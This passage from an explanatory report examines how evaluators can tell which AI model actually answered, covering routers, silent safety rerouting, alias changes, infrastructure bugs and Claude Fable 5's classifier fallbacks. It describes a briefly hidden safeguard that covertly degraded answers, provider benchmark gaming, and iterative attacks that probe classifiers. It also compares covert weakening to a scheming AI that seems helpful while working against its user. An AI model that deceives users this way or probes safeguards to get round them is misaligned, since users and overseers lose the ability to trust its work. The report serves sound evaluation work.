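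All of these rules and standards therefore rely on a statement of which system is being tested, and the EU's powers add a penalty for lying. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from proof. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

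### Buying the product anonymously

An evaluator can check part of a developer's statement without the developer's help by repeating the test after release through an account the developer doesn't link to the evaluator. Before release, the evaluator saves every prompt, setting and answer. After release, someone opens an ordinary paid account and runs the same prompts with the same settings, mixing them with everyday requests over several days so they don't stand out. The evaluator then compares the two sets of answers.

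Running the prompts through the evaluator's known account on the same days also helps. If the known and anonymous accounts give matching results that differ from the earlier ones, something has changed for everyone since the first test, such as the model, its safeguards or the system prompt. If only the known account's results match the earlier ones, the developer may be giving the evaluator special treatment.

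The evaluator needs enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance. If each account answers n independent prompts, and the true rates of harmful answers are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If two accounts have rates of 10% and 5%, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points with 100 prompts per account, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. With 400 prompts per account, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

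The best-known precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers who measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads found nitrogen oxides at many times the legal limit, and in 2015 the company admitted using the software. Checking the car's identity would not have exposed the software, because the laboratory had tested the right car. Exposing it required a test that the software did not detect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites the scandal as an example of how companies can engineer a benchmark result, alongside a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems and a benchmark called CaffeineMark. An AI provider could cheat more easily than Volkswagen did, because it can see which account sent each request.

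At least one benchmark operator, Artificial Analysis, already uses anonymous accounts. It measures the speed and reliability of model endpoints, and its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes a mixture of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and API keys it received specifically for benchmarking. A provider could give a benchmarking key faster service than its customers get, but it would have trouble doing the same for an account it couldn't identify.

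Hiding the account isn't always enough, because a provider can recognise prompts it has seen before. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping some prompts private. SecureBio has a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and it regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It does this to catch models that have learned the answers, but the private tasks would also be useful in an anonymous retest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes an audit designed to hide from the provider which queries are the test. It also notes that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice while researchers were studying political polarisation on the site in 2020.

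A mismatch may come from the evaluator's own equipment. Anthropic tested how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model, and found that the results depended on which processor each run got. When it reran the test on one fixed type of processor, the score for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to 51 times, although the model had not changed. A match can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous automated checks of how a model behaves through its API.

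Some tests can't be repeated this way. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute special access to the probabilities the model assigned to certain tokens, which the institute used to make its tests more realistic. Ordinary customers don't get this access. Someone who sends hundreds of questions about weapons from a new account may also trigger the classifiers, lose the account, or break the provider's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create legal protections for good-faith safety research, which would remove part of that risk. Anthropic doesn't sell the helpful-only version used in the biology tests. It does sell Mythos 5, but it vets each customer by name, so nobody can buy access anonymously.

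## Routing in ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek: one name, several models

An evaluator with an ordinary paid account gets what customers get, but a chat app may serve customers several models under one name. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

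The GPT-5 router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needs tools, and whether the user asks for effort, for example by writing "think hard about this". Smaller "mini" models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. A provider could also send requests to a cheaper model when its servers are busy.

In its simplest form, a router gives each message x a score s(x), which estimates how much the message would benefit from the reasoning model. It then compares the score with a threshold t:

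$$\text{model}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reasoning model} & \text{if } s(x) > t \\ \text{fast model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising t saves money and time by sending more messages to the fast model. It also changes the product's test scores, although the weights of both models stay the same. Suppose the reasoning model solves 80% of a set of problems and the fast model solves 40%. The product scores 68% if the router sends 70% of the problems to the reasoning model, and 60% if it sends 50%. OpenAI keeps training the GPT-5 router on signals such as how often users switch models and which answers they prefer, so s(x) also changes over time.

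A tester can therefore get replies from several models in one conversation. A greeting might go to the fast model, a request for a proof to the reasoning model, and any message sent after the usage limit is reached to a mini model. Each model also receives the earlier replies, including those that other models wrote. If a red-teamer builds an attack over ten messages, it may be impossible to attribute the result to any one model.

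Programmers could choose the reasoning model or its smaller versions directly through the API, but a test there would not have measured the mixture of models in the app. This difference mattered for safety because OpenAI treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and gave it extra safeguards. Someone who typed short, easy-looking biology questions into ChatGPT might have tested mostly the fast model.

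### The launch-day fault

The day after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of launch day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised changes to the router's "decision boundary", the equivalent of t above (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). App results from launch day are therefore a poor guide to GPT-5 even a day later.

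Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The Decoder reported that, within days, ChatGPT had manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes as well as the automatic one, and that users could hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer.

### Sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations to other models to protect users in "acute distress". Later that month, ChatGPT users found that the system was routing conversations well beyond those cases. They looked at the technical data that accompanies each reply and saw that an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety was writing some of the answers.

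*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges. In one pair of prompts, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which included the user's name for ChatGPT, went to the safety model. Because the data came from OpenAI's own service, it is good evidence that the switches happened, but it is much weaker evidence for Lex's explanation that the router was policing emotional attachment to the chatbot. The second prompt adds both praise and a name, and earlier messages may also have influenced the router. Sending each prompt many times in fresh conversations would have been a better test.

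OpenAI responded the next day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the "acute distress" of the original announcement. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described the anger of paying users who had lost their preferred model mid-conversation.

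Turley added that each switch was temporary, that the system routed every message separately, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. An evaluator would learn little from asking, because the question "Which model are you?" is also routed separately. It may go back to the default model, which would truthfully give its own name even though another model wrote the previous answer.

The routing could have spoiled the tests in which reaching the right model mattered most. For example, a researcher who selected GPT-4o to study how it treats distressed users might have received another model's answers to the most distressed messages and GPT-4o's answers to the rest.

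### Suspected hacking

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and warned that, while it was adjusting the classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

One such developer noticed on 12 February that the model had become much slower and felt different. The developer turned on logging in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, and found that an older model, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, had completed the request. The developer later reported in the forum thread *Ask HN* (2026) that the switching had returned even after OpenAI verified the account for security work.

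OpenAI confirmed that it was rerouting some users. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, it said it planned to add notices to its Codex products, so the rerouting had started before the notices existed. For API users, OpenAI described a different response, an error with the code cyber_policy, which it still documents for its current API.

An evaluator of hacking skills would much prefer the error, because they could count refused requests and report them separately, whereas a silent switch mixes an older model's failures into the new model's score. Similar complaints have continued. In the forum thread *Issue*, a user described a debug panel showing that a request for GPT-5.6 had gone to GPT-5.5 mini. The user also cited the model's own statement of its name, which is weaker evidence than the panel. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, and a usage limit could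 explain the switch.

### What ChatGPT shows in the GPT-6 era

OpenAI has since moved much of the choice from the router to the user. The Decoder reported earlier in 2026 that OpenAI had moved the automatic mode into a settings menu. According to OpenAI, the "Instant" setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to deeper reasoning, even if the user writes "think harder". The original GPT-5 router checked for phrases of this kind.

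The names in the menu still need decoding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* gives these meanings as of late November 2026:

| What the user has | What answers |
|---|---|
| "GPT-6", from Instant to Extra High | GPT-6 Sol |
| "GPT-6", at Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| "Latest", from Instant to Extra High, in the newest menu | GPT-6.2 |
| A free or Go account | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| The $200 Pro plan, after the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking, at Medium |

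If two evaluators report on "GPT-6 in ChatGPT", one may therefore have tested Sol and the other Astra, which are different models. "Latest" is even less precise, since it meant GPT-5.4 earlier in the year. OpenAI also sells GPT-6.2 in Sol and Astra versions, and its help page does not specify which one "Latest" uses.

ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. After a user reaches a limit on reasoning, it "may continue with another available model". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance, and that workspaces set up for medical routing are an exception to the new rule for Instant. A spoken conversation can also involve two models, because OpenAI has let ChatGPT Voice pass searches and harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra since September 2026.

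An evaluator can use these help pages to work out which model should have answered, but would still need a record for each answer to know which model did.

### Misrouting by accident at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Many suspected the company was saving money. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) blamed bugs and denied that the company ever deliberately lowers quality because of demand.

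One routing bug, related to the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August and affected a small percentage of requests at first, then more from 29 August. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

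The two other faults overlapped with it. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and of Sonnet 4 for just over a week. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. This bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Checking the hash of the weights would not have revealed any of the three faults, because they were in the systems around the model.

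Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). For instance, a coding test that grades only the finished program would miss a mistake that the model later fixed. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different machines, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

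Average scores may also hide a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose a fault makes an affected answer 20 percentage points less likely to be correct. If it affects 1% of requests, the average score falls by 0.2 points, which few benchmarks could detect. If it affects 16%, the score falls by 3.2 points, about as much as chance moves a score of 90% on a test with 100 questions. A user who gets several bad answers in a row has much stronger evidence of a fault, and Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

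Outside evaluators could not easily tell which of their August results to discard. On 9 September, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected. It added Opus 3 three days later, and its full account on 17 September included Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, objected that it was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check individual software components. Such tests would have helped with the compiler bug, but they can miss other faults. In spring 2026, a fault in the coding program Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic reported that the faulty code had passed human reviews, automated reviews and unit tests. Its engineers also struggled to reproduce the fault, partly because an internal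 experiment meant they were testing a slightly different product from the one customers had. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### Names that change target

Aliases can cause the same confusion without a router. On 10 September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its flagship V4 Pro to the new model and charge the new model's price. In *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, lionkor (2026) posted an email to API users that gave the same deadline.

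DeepSeek did not go ahead with the redirection. According to its *Change Log*, the company kept V4 Pro running "in response to user demand". The original announcement still contains the old plan, so an evaluator who read only the announcement would wrongly attribute late-September results for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek did redirect another name, deepseek-v4-flash. Between April and September 2026, it referred to three models in turn: a preview, a retrained version released on 31 July, and V4.1 Flash. On CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, DeepSeek reported 76.7 for the second and 88.1 for the third. A safety report on deepseek-v4-flash from August would therefore have understated the capability of the model behind that name a month later. On 17 October, DeepSeek also put an updated model behind the newer name, deepseek-flash, and the score it reported on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of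 command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

These changes were public, but a program that sent the old name would have kept working with no sign that the model had changed. An evaluator who compared deepseek-v4-flash with deepseek-flash in late September to measure progress would have compared V4.1 Flash with itself. The name deepseek-chat has the longest history, having referred to 11 successive models between May 2024 and April 2026.

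When a developer assigns an existing model name to a new version, hosts do not necessarily do the same. CloudBase, a cloud platform that offers DeepSeek's models, used deepseek-v4-flash for the April preview until 27 September, as its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model* shows. For more than two weeks, the same name referred to the preview on CloudBase and to V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek.

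### What pinning fixes

Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. CloudBase recommended the snapshot deepseek-v4-flash-0731 to customers who were losing the preview. The dated name should keep leading to the same weights even if the provider releases newer models. Readers can also see which release the evaluator meant to test.

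Pinning a dated snapshot does not guarantee that the provider serves it. The provider can also add a system prompt, change the serving software or retire the model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Anthropic's 2025 bugs would have affected a pinned Sonnet 4 as well. Chat apps rarely offer dated snapshots. In February 2026, OpenAI updated the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name.

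*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often endpoints change under a fixed name by monitoring 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each request returned a single token and the probabilities the model had assigned to the candidate tokens, which can reveal small changes at very low cost. The paper reported 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of those changes, 34 involved models with public weights, whose users might have expected the most stability.

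That last figure also depends on how many of the 189 endpoints served public models, so it does not show that these models change more often. A shift in probabilities does not prove that the weights changed, since new software or hardware could also cause it. When the researchers asked some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. An evaluator who pins a version should therefore still repeat a few fixed prompts throughout the test to catch any change.

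### The case for routing, and for a label

Routing saves time and money, because reasoning models are slow and expensive and most messages don't need one. Many users also don't want to choose a model. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described the "jumble" of model names, reasoning levels and subscriptions that people had to sort through. Safety is an even stronger reason for routing. If one model handles suicidal users better than another, sending those users to it may matter more than giving them the model they chose.

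Users may have reasons to prefer a model that the provider considers worse. DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed, but enough customers wanted V4 Pro that the company kept offering it. A business that has tested its software with one model takes a risk by switching to another, even if the new model is better.

Providers could keep the benefits of routing and still show which model answered. OpenAI's API already reveals when a request has triggered a safeguard, through the cyber_policy error, and Anthropic's apps show a notice when a classifier hands a request to another Claude model. These disclosures weaken the main argument for secrecy, which is that attackers could use a label to detect safeguards and reword the request until the stronger model answers. Discretion is easier to justify with distressed users, who might take a prominent notice as a rejection.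 A label that appears only when someone looks for it, like the one ChatGPT added in August 2025, would mostly avoid that problem. Evaluators would also need the label in the data their programs receive, because they can't hover over thousands of answers to read it.

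## Claude Fable 5, 2026: a classifier decides which model answers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it labelled most of the answers it substituted for Fable's normal ones. If a safety classifier stopped a request in one of the company's apps, another Claude model answered and a notice identified that model. But for one kind of request, Anthropic weakened Fable's own answers without notice. Testers had to decide how to score answers they knew came from another model, and for about two days they also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened Fable's answers.

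### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights and extra safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would stop Fable from answering: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model to copy Claude's abilities. The company set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model sooner, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the harmless question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch.

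To check for hacking, the probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe can only work once Fable 5 has started on a prompt, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems* can't be right that flagged prompts never reach Fable 5, at least for hacking. In a test where the task was to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable may therefore have done much of a task before another model takes over.

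Anthropic handled flagged requests differently depending on how the tester reached the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. Claude Code also switched to Opus 4.8, but it recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it. Through the API, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned a reason. Developers could resend the request to another model or opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. The same biology test could produce a full set of answers from two models in the app but, by default, only Fable's answers through the API, with gaps where requests were blocked.

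Anthropic's summary of test results gives scores for both versions on only four benchmarks. The scores are almost identical where the classifiers seldom triggered. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both scored 85.0%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable's trials. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 on its own 82.7%.

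Those figures allow a rough estimate of how the mixed trials went. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the 79.1% of trials it finished alone, the mixed trials must have scored about 70%:

$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 70.3 \approx 84.3$$

This is well below Opus 4.8's own average. The classifier may have picked out harder tasks, or switching models mid-task may have hurt performance. The estimate could also be wrong, because Fable may have scored above or below 88% on the remaining tasks. Anthropic would have to publish results for each task to settle this.

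For most other benchmarks, Anthropic gave a score for only one version. It tested Mythos on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Fable on FrontierCode, a programming test. It left Fable out of its hacking results because Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It also left Fable out of ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Customers who can buy only Fable therefore can't rely on some of the scores in the summary, especially those in biology.

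### The safeguard users could not see

Anthropic also limited Fable's help in a fourth area, "frontier LLM development". It disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card but not in the launch post. Its examples were the pipelines for a model's first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. The company would instead make Fable less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

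Prompt modification changes the text before the model processes it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes the model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and engineers can add a fixed list v to one of these lists, h, while the model is working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here v is a direction that the engineers have linked to some behaviour, and α sets how strongly they push the model towards it.

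Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the serving software replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, together they hold only 200,000. A provider can apply an addition of that size to one request and omit it from the next.

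An evaluator could not have distinguished any of these three techniques from an ordinary failure. Good models sometimes write faulty training code, so one weak answer would not have proved that the model had been weakened. A hash of the original weights would have matched, because none of the techniques changes that file. The model would also have passed an identity test on everyday prompts, because the weakening applied only to requests that Anthropic's system had selected. Comparing Fable with an unweakened Mythos might have revealed the difference, but few evaluators had access to Mythos.

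An evaluator without Mythos could have written the same programming task in two versions, one about training a language model and the other about, say, forecasting the weather. A consistent gap in performance across many such pairs would have been suspicious, but it would have been weak evidence because a model may be better at one subject than the other.

Anthropic's early prototypes might have been easier for outsiders to detect because they caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what the company called apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress, so outsiders may have one less sign to look for.

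The 0.03% figure was also less reassuring for evaluators than for most customers. Few people ask Claude to help train a frontier model, but a benchmark of AI research skill might consist almost entirely of such requests, so a safeguard that affects three requests in 10,000 overall could affect most of the benchmark's tasks. The evaluator would then report that the model was poor at AI research, which is one of the abilities that safety researchers most want to measure.

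### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic gave its reason for secrecy only when it abandoned the policy. In a statement quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

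The reasoning about attackers is sound. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains that many automated attacks send a long series of altered prompts and use each block or success to choose the next one. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method that beat Anthropic's classifiers this way. If the only response is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has little to learn from. But the same post asks why, if hiding safeguards works so well, Anthropic did not also hide the ones for hacking. Anthropic's explanation is only a partial answer. It suggests that the company had robust visible safeguards ready for the other areas but not for this one.

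The claim about false positives is harder to accept, because secrecy prevented anyone outside from checking it. When Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked harmless requests, users complained, and their complaints helped the company improve the classifiers. This time, users couldn't see when the model had been weakened by mistake, so they couldn't report it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic could have widened the restriction later without outsiders knowing why the model had got worse.

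Much technical safety research, such as work on training models to be safe, uses the same methods as frontier development. The post's writer had spoken to many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, which made them reluctant to use Fable at all. According to Understanding AI, critics also worried that academics would not be able to benchmark the model.

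Other objections were about power. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the weakened Fable to a scheming AI, one that appears helpful while secretly working against its user, although here the deception was arranged by the company and did not come from the model's own goals.

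Some critics of the secrecy accepted the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly commercial, reasons not to help others build frontier models, but that hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake. This distinction is useful to evaluators because they can work around a restriction they know about.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Soon afterwards, one person who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when they saw a notice that they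 had been switched to Opus 4.8. The answer was so good that they would not have detected the switch without the notice.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect the reversal, replacing its description of the hidden safeguard with a description of the visible one. A changelog notes the change, and a passage on the model's welfare mentions "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but the original explanation can now be found mainly where other people quoted it. Anthropic said only that the visible version would start to arrive that week, so an evaluator who tested Fable's AI research skills in its first days can't be sure which results to discard.

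Even a tester with early access may not have known about the hidden safeguard, or may have known and not told its readers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable before release with Anthropic's support, but its launch-day summary lists only the guardrails for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation.

### How testers scored the diverted answers

Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. That score includes answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, which handled about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On GDPval-AA, the index's office-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks, so how much of a score comes from another model depends heavily on the subject.

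The blending probably made little difference to most of these results. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable scored 53%, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% on its own. If Opus did as well on those questions as on the whole exam, it contributed about four of Fable's 53 points.

Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and hacking. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the four benchmarks this mainly affected, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th on that benchmark.

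The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points, all from correct answers by Opus 4.8, which therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in Fable's higher score. That score is still close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 answers these questions well enough to replace Fable on more than a third of them and leave the total almost unchanged. A normal-looking score is no evidence that the named model produced the answers, particularly on a benchmark where most leading models score highly.

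The lower score is an equally misleading measure of what Fable knows. Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so Fable itself answered at most 62.4%. Fable got 55.56% of the full set right, which means it was correct on at least 89% of the questions it answered. But the lower score does accurately describe what an API customer would get without setting up fallback.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools, reports separate results for tasks Fable handled alone and tasks in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. On the tasks Fable handled alone, its pass rate was 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, Fable's pass rate was 17.6%. Across all tasks, Fable scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

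Separating the tasks is the most informative of these approaches, because it keeps another model's work out of Fable's score without counting a refusal as a lack of skill. However, the comparison covers only tasks that Fable's classifiers allowed, and those could suit some models better than others. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The organisers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined score of 21.0%. A score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were mixed, so the figures may not all come from the same set of tasks.

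ARC Prize did not run its verified tests on the model. Anthropic keeps all prompts to its Mythos-class models, and their answers, for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. ARC Prize depends on keeping its test questions private and declined to hand them over on those terms. The policy applied to its questions even though they were abstract puzzles with no obvious connection to weapons or hacking.

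### The July return: same name, stricter classifier

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, following a US government export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Anthropic said it had trained the classifier while "working closely with the government". Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

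Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, measured Fable before its June launch and again after its return. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. The company's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop to the new classifier, and the pattern of the losses supports this. Scores fell only from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involved building and connecting systems, but from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involved diagnosing faults from a system's records. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

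Mercor's June results also allow an estimate of how often the classifier intervened. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports that Fable was 26 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the diagnosis tasks. If Opus did as well as usual on the tasks it took over, it would have had to take over about three quarters of all the diagnosis tasks (19.3 ÷ 26) to cause the whole 19.3-point drop. The true share could be quite different, because the margins of error are several points wide and Opus may have taken over some tasks half finished. Still, a drop this large suggests that Opus was doing much of the diagnosis under Fable's name.

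The size of such a drop also depends on how the tester scores diverted tasks. Suppose a benchmark has twelve debugging tasks, the classifier diverts nine of them, and the tester gives each of those zero. Fable would then score only 25% even if it solved the other three perfectly. In Mercor's tests, blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8, which could still earn points on them.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

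Anthropic kept the two-version design when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1's classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code and produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

The name Mythos 5.1 doesn't identify a single set of safeguards either. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for people it has vetted for life sciences, and in September it was planning to relax the cyber safeguards for people vetted for security work. But when Anthropic explains its own tests, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". A vetted biologist may therefore be unable to reproduce a published Mythos score on hacking, even with the same weights and product name.

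Vals AI again tested the new model with fallback, this time to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports scores that count every task with fallback as a failure. Counted this way, the overall index falls only from 67.87% to 66.85%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 falls from 85.02% to 79.03%. SRE Bench (site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running) falls further, from 22.90% to 10.69%, because other models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks.

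In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a blended score of 66, with fallback models producing about 4% of the output tokens. That percentage can't be compared with the 8% reported in June, which counted tasks rather than tokens. The June and September scores aren't comparable either, because the company had changed some of the benchmarks in its index. Fable 5 scored 62 on the September version, so the improvement was four points, not the one point suggested by Fable 5's June score.

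Fable 5.2 uses the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged questions about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. No model answers attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. A broad safety test of Fable 5.2 in the app may therefore include answers from three models and some prompts with no answer.

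The classifiers check everything the model processes, including files, web pages and stored memories, so a document in the test can trigger a switch even if the question is innocent. Once a conversation has switched, it stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the third message of a ten-message attack triggers the classifier, Opus may answer all the rest. Users can turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses at a blocked request instead. This setting is better for an evaluator who wants only Fable's answers. API users have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic returns a block with the code for a successful request, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake it for a blank answer.

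Anthropic also changes the classifiers between releases. It updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August, and the update was to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. For a time, two evaluators could have sent the same biology question to the same Fable model through different companies and had it screened by different classifiers.

### A score for the model or for the product

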